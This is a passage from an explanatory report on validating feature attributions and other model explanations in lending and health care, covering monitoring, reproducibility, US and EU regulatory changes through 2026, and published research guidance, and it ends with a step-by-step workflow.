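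The third check matters more as banks rewrite their explanations for non-specialists. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* quotes a data scientist whose business colleagues could not understand SHAP plots because they were used to regression coefficients. The data scientist built a "translation layer" by hand, classifying each feature's effect as linear, inverse or complex. Another participant used a language model to make Shapley values easier to read, and a third stressed that people have to keep checking such output.

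Some of that checking could be automated. A program can confirm that every factor in the text has a score, that the factors are in the right order and that each effect has the correct sign. It cannot easily catch an invented cause, such as the claim that an applicant's debt "shows poor planning". For refusal letters, a fixed list of approved phrases is safer than free text.

### Health care

One deployment in the 2020 interviews was for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. The organisation used counterfactual explanations instead of attributions because it wanted to flag errors in people's applications and explain how to correct them. It used training data to keep the suggested changes realistic, and it let domain experts rule out impossible ones. Anyone can check a suggested change by making it in the application and rerunning the model.

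Clinical systems are harder to check, because an attribution can match doctors' judgments without being faithful to the model. In the trial by Kraft and colleagues, comparing the sleep-scoring assistant's markings with those of specialists did not show whether the assistant relied on breathing and pulse, as its attributions suggested.

A hospital considering such a system could hide the breathing and pulse signals from the model and score the same recordings again, ideally with a model trained to handle missing signals. If the markings hardly changed, the attributions would be suspect. If they changed a lot, the model would depend on those signals, and the sleep specialists would have to decide whether that was acceptable. Good agreement with one clinic's annotations would not show that it was, since another hospital may record breathing with different equipment.

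The trial lasted only a few sessions per person, so it is not evidence of how staff use explanations after months of routine work.

### Monitoring after launch

A model's inputs and their relationship to the outcome can both change after launch. In the 2020 interviews, one organisation could already measure how much each feature was drifting but wanted to "cross-reference" this with how much each feature affected the model. Attributions can measure that effect immediately, whereas a lender may wait a year or more to see who defaults.

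Attributions can also reveal changes that checks on single features miss. Suppose half of all applicants have debt and half have a short credit history, independently of each other. With a baseline of zeros, the average Shapley value for debt is 0.75. If the population then changes so that everyone with debt has a short history and nobody else does, each feature is still present in half of the applicants, and a separate check on each finds no drift. But the average Shapley value for debt rises to 1.25. The average risk score also rises, from 2.75 to 3.75, so a lender that monitors only outputs would notice a change too, but the attributions would show that debt and short history were responsible.

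Monitoring only works if the baseline stays fixed. Suppose the lender compares each month's applicants with all the other applicants from the same month and tracks the average Shapley value of each feature. That average is always zero, however the applicant pool changes, because swapping the applicant and the reference reverses the sign of every score, and each pair cancels out. The applicants from the launch month would make a better baseline.

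Attributions also miss some important changes. If debt becomes a stronger predictor of default but the model and its inputs stay the same, every attribution stays the same while the predictions get worse. Detecting this requires data on actual outcomes. One participant in *Trade-offs in Financial AI* described quarterly checks based on R-squared and absolute errors, which had helped identify problems such as a dip in the input data.

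Too many alerts are also a problem. A lender that tests 17 features every month at the 5% significance level should expect about 0.85 false alarms a month when nothing has changed. A threshold based on the size of change that would affect decisions or refusal reasons is more useful than significance alone.

### Versions, seeds and computing costs

A lender may have to reproduce its reason for refusing an applicant long after the decision. To do this, it has to keep the applicant's data, the versions of the model and the explanation software, the reference group, the feature groups, the number of samples and the random seed. A fixed seed makes a result repeatable but no more accurate. If the reasons are in the wrong order because the lender used too few samples, rerunning the calculation with the same seed will repeat the mistake.

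A routine recalibration can change the reasons a lender gives applicants, even if the model ranks the applicants exactly as before. Sudjianto and Burakov show that a simple linear recalibration multiplies every score by the same number, so the leading reason stays the same if the reference people do. But if the lender uses people who "just passed" as the reference and defines that group as a band of fixed width on the new scale, different people may fall inside it, which can change the reasons.

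A sensible precaution is to store a few hundred applications and recompute their attributions after every update. Because the stored applications stay the same, any change in the attributions must come from the model, the software or the settings.

The amount of computation depends mostly on the number of feature groups. With six groups, exact Shapley values for one applicant take 2⁶ = 64 model runs per reference person, or 3,200 runs for 50 reference people. With 20 groups, they would take about 52 million runs, so a program would have to estimate the values. TreeSHAP scores single features faster, but Sudjianto and Burakov warn that adding up its scores does not, in general, give the correct score for a group.

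How quickly an explanation is needed depends on its use. A bank can compute the attributions for a refusal letter overnight. Participants in *Trade-offs in Financial AI* described investigators who had to clear financial crime cases in one to three days, and customer service staff who would ignore a tool that took an hour. Another participant warned that counterfactual explanations require a search that takes a lot of computation on a large model. A bank can reduce computation by running a fast attribution method on every case and slower tests only on refusals, complaints and a random sample.

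### Who acts on an alert

An alert is useless if nobody has the authority to respond. The Federal Reserve's guidance recommends clear roles, and describes effective challengers as people with enough expertise, independence and standing in the organisation to bring about changes. It leaves the details to each bank. A lender could divide the work like this:

| Alert | Likely cause | Who acts first |
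|---|---|---|
| Stored applications get different scores | New software, settings or model | Engineers, who hold back new notices until they find the cause |
| Average attributions move, but stored applications do not | Different applicants or a broken data feed | The team that owns the data |
| Errors rise while attributions stay the same | The link between features and default has changed | Validators, who decide whether to retrain |
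| Refusal reasons change after recalibration | Different reference group | Compliance staff |

The second row needs particular care. If a data supplier starts to send zeros for missing debt figures, the average score for debt will fall, and the model will approve people it should refuse. Retraining on the faulty data would make the problem permanent.

### Legal duties in late 2026

US rules in this area changed considerably in 2025 and 2026. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7, the model-risk guidance that banks had used since 2011, with the guidance described above, known as SR 26-2. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the agencies also rescinded their 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

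SR 26-2 is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of the law or unsafe practices.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars about refusal notices, 2022-03 and 2023-03, both withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The first had confirmed that lenders using complex algorithms still owe applicants accurate reasons for a refusal. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the withdrawal did not affect the underlying law or its official interpretation. A lender still can't excuse a vague notice by saying its model is too complicated.

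The third change, described in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, is an April 2026 rule that removed the "effects test" for discrimination. Under that test, a lending policy could be unlawful because of its effects on a protected group, even without any intent to discriminate. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Regulation B still prohibits treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, so lenders still have reason to check whether a model uses one.

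| Rule or guidance | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regulation B's duty to give specific reasons | In force |
| CFPB's official interpretation of that duty | In force |
| CFPB circulars 2022-03 and 2023-03 | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| SR 11-7 on model risk | Replaced by SR 26-2 in April 2026 |
| Effects test in Regulation B | Removed from July 2026 |

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents, which it calls novel and rapidly evolving. If a bank computes Shapley values for a conventional credit model and has a language model turn them into a letter, the guidance covers the credit model but not the language model. Regulation B covers the letter, so a false reason is a violation whichever program introduced it.

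In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* adds that they can contest such decisions and ask for human intervention. These rights do not depend on a particular attribution method. Two of the finance professionals interviewed said that European banking authorities do not allow black-box models, such as neural networks, in decision-making. Their statement is evidence of how they experience supervision, not a quotation from the law, but it would explain why some banks avoid complex models altogether.

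### Several methods in one system

There is little public evidence that deployed systems apply several attribution methods to the same decisions. The table of deployments by Bhatt and colleagues lists one technique for each use. The credit firm compared Shapley values with LIME but then chose one, and it used Integrated Gradients for a separate task, moderating text. FinRegLab's comparison of tools was a research project, and Sudjianto and Burakov used simulated applicants and a public dataset.

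Firms may be doing more than they publish, since a lender has little to gain from revealing that its tools disagree. Lenders also have a practical reason to use only one method for refusal notices. They must give the applicant the principal reasons, and a lender with two conflicting lists would have to explain why it sent one and not the other.

A lender can still use a second method without applying it to every decision. Each month, it could draw a random sample of refusals, remove the factors one at a time and compare the results with the reasons it gave applicants. If removing an unlisted factor would have reversed a decision, the lender would send the case to the validators, who could change the selection rule for future applicants.

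## What the published guidance recommends

Researchers wrote most of the published advice on checking attributions, much of it for other researchers. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020), the oldest of the five main papers, covers methods that work with any kind of model and illustrates common mistakes with small simulations. Earlier sections have drawn on the findings of the other four. The table compares the recommendations of all five.

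| Guidance | Written for | Main instruction | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molnar and colleagues | Practitioners in any field | State the goal first and start with a simple model | Simulations, and published comparisons of simple and complex models |
| Chen and colleagues (2024) | Computational biologists | Run several methods with varied settings | Examples from published papers |
| Zhou, Huang and Li | Genomics researchers | Run at least three methods, then test them | A survey of 3,575 papers and a benchmark |
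| Sarpong and Commey | Authors and reviewers | Report ten items with every attribution | A review of 105 works, many of them mathematical |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | Authors and reviewers | Define a testable goal and evaluate with users | Surveys of papers and practitioners |

### Advice on doing the analysis

Molnar and colleagues recommend that practitioners state their goals in detail before any analysis. To show why, they trained a model on 20 features of random noise to predict an outcome that was also random. The model overfitted, so it relied on features that had no predictive value. SHAP values showed this reliance, while permutation importance on new data rated every feature irrelevant. Both results are correct, because SHAP measured which features the model used and permutation importance measured which ones improved its predictions.

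The published guidance also warns about testing many features at once. If an analyst tests 50 irrelevant features at the 5% significance level, there is a 92% chance that at least one will look important. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, to 0.1% in this case, removes most of these false alarms but also hides some real effects.

In their 2024 guide for biologists, Chen and colleagues warn against relying on a single method, leaving the scores uninterpreted, and showing only selected cases. Scores for individual letters of DNA mean little until a program has grouped the high-scoring letters into recurring patterns that a biologist can recognise. As an example of fuller reporting, they cite the developers of BPNet, a model of protein binding, who reported all 51 patterns they found and explained which ones they kept. They also recommend measuring the stability of every method.

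Their advice for when methods conflict is weaker. They recommend judging each method's faithfulness by comparing its explanations with real data or expert knowledge. But that comparison tests plausibility rather than faithfulness, so it could not settle the conflict between the loan applicant's two correct lists.

Zhou, Huang and Li sort their seven guidelines by the effort required:

- **Low effort, which they consider mandatory.** Use at least three methods of different kinds and report how far they agree. Compare the scores with random ones. Choose numerical criteria before looking at any explanations, and report results for all test cases.
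- **Moderate effort.** Run faithfulness tests against a random baseline, and repeat them under different conditions, such as confident and uncertain predictions.
- **High effort.** Run laboratory experiments. Draw the targets from the whole range of scores, register them in advance and report the failures.

Their survey of papers suggests that even the first group would change normal practice. Nearly half of the studies judged explanations by eye, and fewer than 3% ran laboratory experiments.

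The most questionable recommendation is that researchers should stop if methods strongly disagree or do little better than chance, because the explanations are probably unreliable. The guidance sets no threshold for how much disagreement is too much. Applied strictly, the rule would have excluded the guidance's own results for the protein CTCF, where every method located the binding site fairly well although the methods agreed poorly overall. It would also reject both correct lists for the loan applicant.

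### Two checklists for reporting

The ten items on the list by Sarpong and Commey fall into three groups:

1. **The question.** The model and the output being explained; what counts as a feature and how the scores are displayed; the baseline.
2. **The method.** The value function or the way inputs are altered; the path or sampling scheme; the mathematical properties the method satisfies; the number of samples, the seeds and the uncertainty.
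3. **The evidence.** The result of a randomisation test; at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability; the known failures that could apply.

The guidance includes a completed checklist for an imaginary credit model with 14 columns. The entry lists the baseline (1,000 training records), a randomisation test that the attribution passes, and a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. It is short and would let another analyst repeat the work.

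The checklist's example reports an infidelity of 0.012 without the score that random attributions would get, so a reader cannot tell whether 0.012 is good. It also omits the stability measure that the checklist requires. Since even this example is incomplete, reviewers should check the entries as well as count them.

The checklist also has no item on the attribution's purpose, which is where Moshkovitz and colleagues begin. Their five recommendations are that a paper should define its goal precisely, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness in a way that suits the goal, describe a real application, and evaluate the explanation with people in that setting. They give counterfactual explanations as a good example of a defined goal, because "the smallest feasible change that alters the decision" specifies what to look for and how to check it.

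The two lists complement each other. A lender could meet all five points and still forget to record the baseline, or report all ten items after computing an attribution for the wrong question.

### NIST, ISO/IEC and data protection

Official documents are mostly less specific about testing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2021) proposed four principles for explainable AI. One, explanation accuracy, requires an explanation to correctly reflect how the system produced its output. This is the same as faithfulness, and the user still needs a way to test for it. Under another, knowledge limits, a system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output. This is a good reason to withhold both the prediction and its explanation when an applicant is unlike anyone in the training data.

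NIST also has a broader AI Risk Management Framework, with a voluntary online companion called the Playbook. The Playbook's *Measure* page tells organisations to identify and apply "appropriate methods and metrics" and to document anything they cannot measure. This is sensible for a lender's records, but it doesn't specify whether to use a deletion test or a randomisation test. NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework and will update the Playbook afterwards.

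The most detailed official document is ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification from two international standards bodies. It describes explanation methods and gives guidance on which objectives each one suits. One clause, about two of the roughly 65 pages, covers how to evaluate the part of a system that produces explanations.

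The March 2025 ISO/IEC draft defines two terms that are useful for testing. A "rationale" identifies causes that affected the system's decision, while a "justification" gives grounds that would suffice for the decision, whether or not the system used them. Because the draft counts both as explanations, a supplier could honestly offer an "explanation" that was never meant to be faithful, so a buyer should ask which kind it is.

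The draft also defines "behavioural accuracy" as how well the outcomes people expect from an explanation match the system's actual decisions. The loan applicant's Shapley values have poor behavioural accuracy if people subtract them to predict decisions. Subtracting the value for debt leaves 5, which suggests another refusal at a cutoff of 4, but clearing the debt would get the loan approved.

In data protection, the European right to meaningful information about automated decisions leaves the choice of both method and test to the organisation.

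### Several methods, one method or a readable model

The main dispute is over where practitioners should put their effort. Chen and colleagues recommend running several attribution methods, as do Zhou, Huang and Li. Han and colleagues recommend choosing a method that is faithful to the model for the purpose at hand. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recommends using a model that people can read, so that no separate explanation is needed.

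The reason to use several methods is that nobody knows in advance which assumption will matter. Running a second method usually takes little compute, and no single method has been best everywhere in published benchmarks. For example, an engineer who computed only the loan applicant's Shapley values would miss the full effect of clearing the debt.

People who favor starting with the goal can reply that the engineer should have asked what clearing the debt would do and measured that directly. Running more methods produces disagreements that are little help in identifying which method is faithful, and it gives people more results to choose from by habit or intuition.

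The loan model also illustrates the case for readable models. With features of 0 or 1 and a cutoff of 4, its whole decision rule is to refuse applicants who have both debt and a short credit history. That excludes only two of the eight possible kinds of applicant. Missed payments have the applicant's largest Shapley value, but anyone who reads the rule can see that they never affect the decision.

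The other two approaches can give the same answer with more work. If the output is the decision, with a refusal counted as 1, the Shapley values are (0, 0.5, 0.5). Removing one feature at a time gives (0, 1, 1). The mistake was to explain the score when the question was about the decision. A practitioner could have avoided it by defining the goal, or noticed it by running a second method.

The evidence that readable models can perform well is stronger than many engineers assume. Molnar and colleagues cite a comparison across a large collection of datasets in which simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. They also cite Baesens et al. (2003), who found simple classifiers competitive for credit scoring, and a 2015 update with the warning that a newer or more complex classifier is not necessarily better. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says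 that most people do not even try to build a readable model.

These comparisons are now old, and "more than 90%" can still leave a gap that matters. If a complex model would prevent 1,000 defaults a year and a simple one 900, the lender has to decide whether a readable model is worth 100 extra defaults. Molnar and colleagues advise choosing the complex model only if its advantage is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. They accept that deciding what is large enough is a judgement.

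Even when a model is readable, someone can read it correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about what causes the outcome. In another simulation by Molnar and colleagues, a linear model with five features explained 94% of the variation in the outcome. All five coefficients were about the same size, yet three of the features did not cause the outcome.

### Where the advice conflicts

A team can follow most of this advice, because much of it applies at different stages. The team can define the question, try a readable model, choose a method that fits the question, and then check the result with a second method. The paper by Moshkovitz and colleagues suggests that the camps share a lot, since Rudin and two of the three people who wrote the paper by Han and colleagues also worked on it. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer readable models where feasible, but note that nobody knows how to build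 readable versions of many modern models, including large language models.

Two conflicts remain. The first is whether to use a readable model for high-stakes decisions when it is somewhat less accurate than a black box. Rudin argues that explaining black boxes in such cases is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause serious harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* expresses doubt that a black box is ever necessary for high-stakes decisions. Defenders of complex models can answer that the readable model's extra errors also harm people.

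*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* adds to Rudin's case with the conjecture that explanations of single predictions can be useful for every input only if the model is already simple. If so, they would be dependable mainly for simple models, which need them least. But this is a conjecture, and an engineer looking for one bug may need useful explanations for only a few inputs.

For decisions such as credit refusals, the stronger case is for using a readable model by default and requiring evidence to justify any other kind. Lenders can measure in advance how much accuracy they would lose with a readable model, but errors in an explanation of another model are hard to detect. For images, DNA and free text, there may be no readable model to compare.

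The other conflict is over what it means when methods disagree. Zhou, Huang and Li treat disagreement as a sign of unreliable explanations. Sarpong and Commey would call it substantive only after ruling out differences in what the methods compute, and then sampling error. Checking in that order is better than stopping as soon as methods disagree. A sensible compromise is to stop when methods that should agree do not, and nobody can find out why.

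### One order of work

The table below combines the advice in the order a team would use it. The last column gives the basis for each step, including experiments described in earlier sections.

| Step | Record to keep | Withhold when | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the question, the reader and the decision it affects | One sentence, written before anyone sees a score | Nobody can say what the answer would change | Expert opinion, supported by proofs and simulations |
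| 2. Compare a readable model with the complex one on unseen data | Both error rates and the reason for the choice | The model predicts poorly and the claim is about the world | Experiments |
| 3. Choose the output, features, baseline, value function and method | The settings on the ten-item checklist | Equally suitable baselines give different main reasons | Proofs and experiments |
| 4. Repeat with new seeds and more samples | How much each score varies | The order keeps changing | Proofs and experiments |
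| 5. Run a randomisation test, and a faithfulness test against random rankings | All results, including failures | The attribution ignores the model or does no better than chance | Experiments, though the metrics often conflict |
| 6. Add a method that differs in one known assumption | Both lists and the cause of any gap | The gap has no explanation | Mostly expert opinion |
| 7. Check the exact claim by changing the input and rerunning the model | The change and the new output | The model contradicts the claim | Proofs and experiments |
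| 8. Try it with its intended readers, on cases drawn at random | Every case, including misreadings | People misread it or make worse decisions | Experiments, with mixed results |

The steps put quick decisions before laborious tests, so a team may be able to stop early. If the loan applicant asks how to get approved, step 1 shows that the question is about changes to the input. The team can then go straight to step 7 and find, without computing any attributions, that clearing the debt is enough.

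Suppose instead that the bank wants to break the applicant's score of 7.5 into parts for a risk report. It keeps its existing model and chooses Shapley values with a baseline of zeros. It calculates the values exactly, so it doesn't need the repeats in step 4. In step 6, removing features one at a time reveals the joint effect of debt and short history, which the team records. In step 7, the team checks two sentences based on the same attribution. It can publish "Debt accounts for 2.5 of the 7.5 points, with joint effects shared equally," which is correct. It must leave out "Clearing the debt would lower the score by 2.5," because the score would fall by 4.5.

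How much a team should withhold depends on the problem. If only the order of the features is unstable, the team can list them without ranking them. If the attribution fails a randomisation test, it should withhold the whole list. If the model is inaccurate for people with short credit histories, it should withhold the prediction too.

A lender that must give an applicant specific reasons cannot leave them out when no explanation passes. It should instead decide the case another way or replace the model. This is a strong practical reason to do step 2 early, before the company builds a product around a model it cannot explain.

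A small team may not have the resources for all eight steps. Steps 1 and 7 should come first, because they take little effort and catch answers to the wrong question. The comparison with random rankings in step 5 should come next, since it can show that an attribution contains no useful information. Trials with users are expensive, but they are hard to avoid if the explanation is supposed to improve people's decisions.

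### Whether following a checklist helps

None of the five papers reports a trial comparing teams that followed its advice with teams that did not. Sarpong and Commey describe their checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Moshkovitz and colleagues point to earlier work that meets each of their five points separately, which shows that the points are achievable but not that they lead to better explanations. Zhou, Huang and Li say that even their low-effort guidelines would be a substantial improvement on current practice. Their benchmark supports their criticism of current practice by showing how badly attributions can fail when nobody tests them, but it does not test whether following the guidelines helps.

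The evidence for single steps is better. Tests with known answers have exposed faulty software, and random controls have revealed problems with metrics. But a team might run every test and then ignore the results, much as the fraud analysts ignored their doubts about fake explanations. A completed checklist could even do harm by making managers trust a weak explanation.

A direct trial of the checklist would be simple to design but would need many teams. Researchers could plant a fault in some models and leave others clean, then randomly assign teams to work with or without the checklist. They would count the faults each group found, the clean models it wrongly rejected and the hours it spent. If 50% of teams found the fault without the checklist and 70% found it with the checklist, the trial would need about 93 teams per group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Most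 of the studies of practitioners described earlier had fewer than 50 participants in total.
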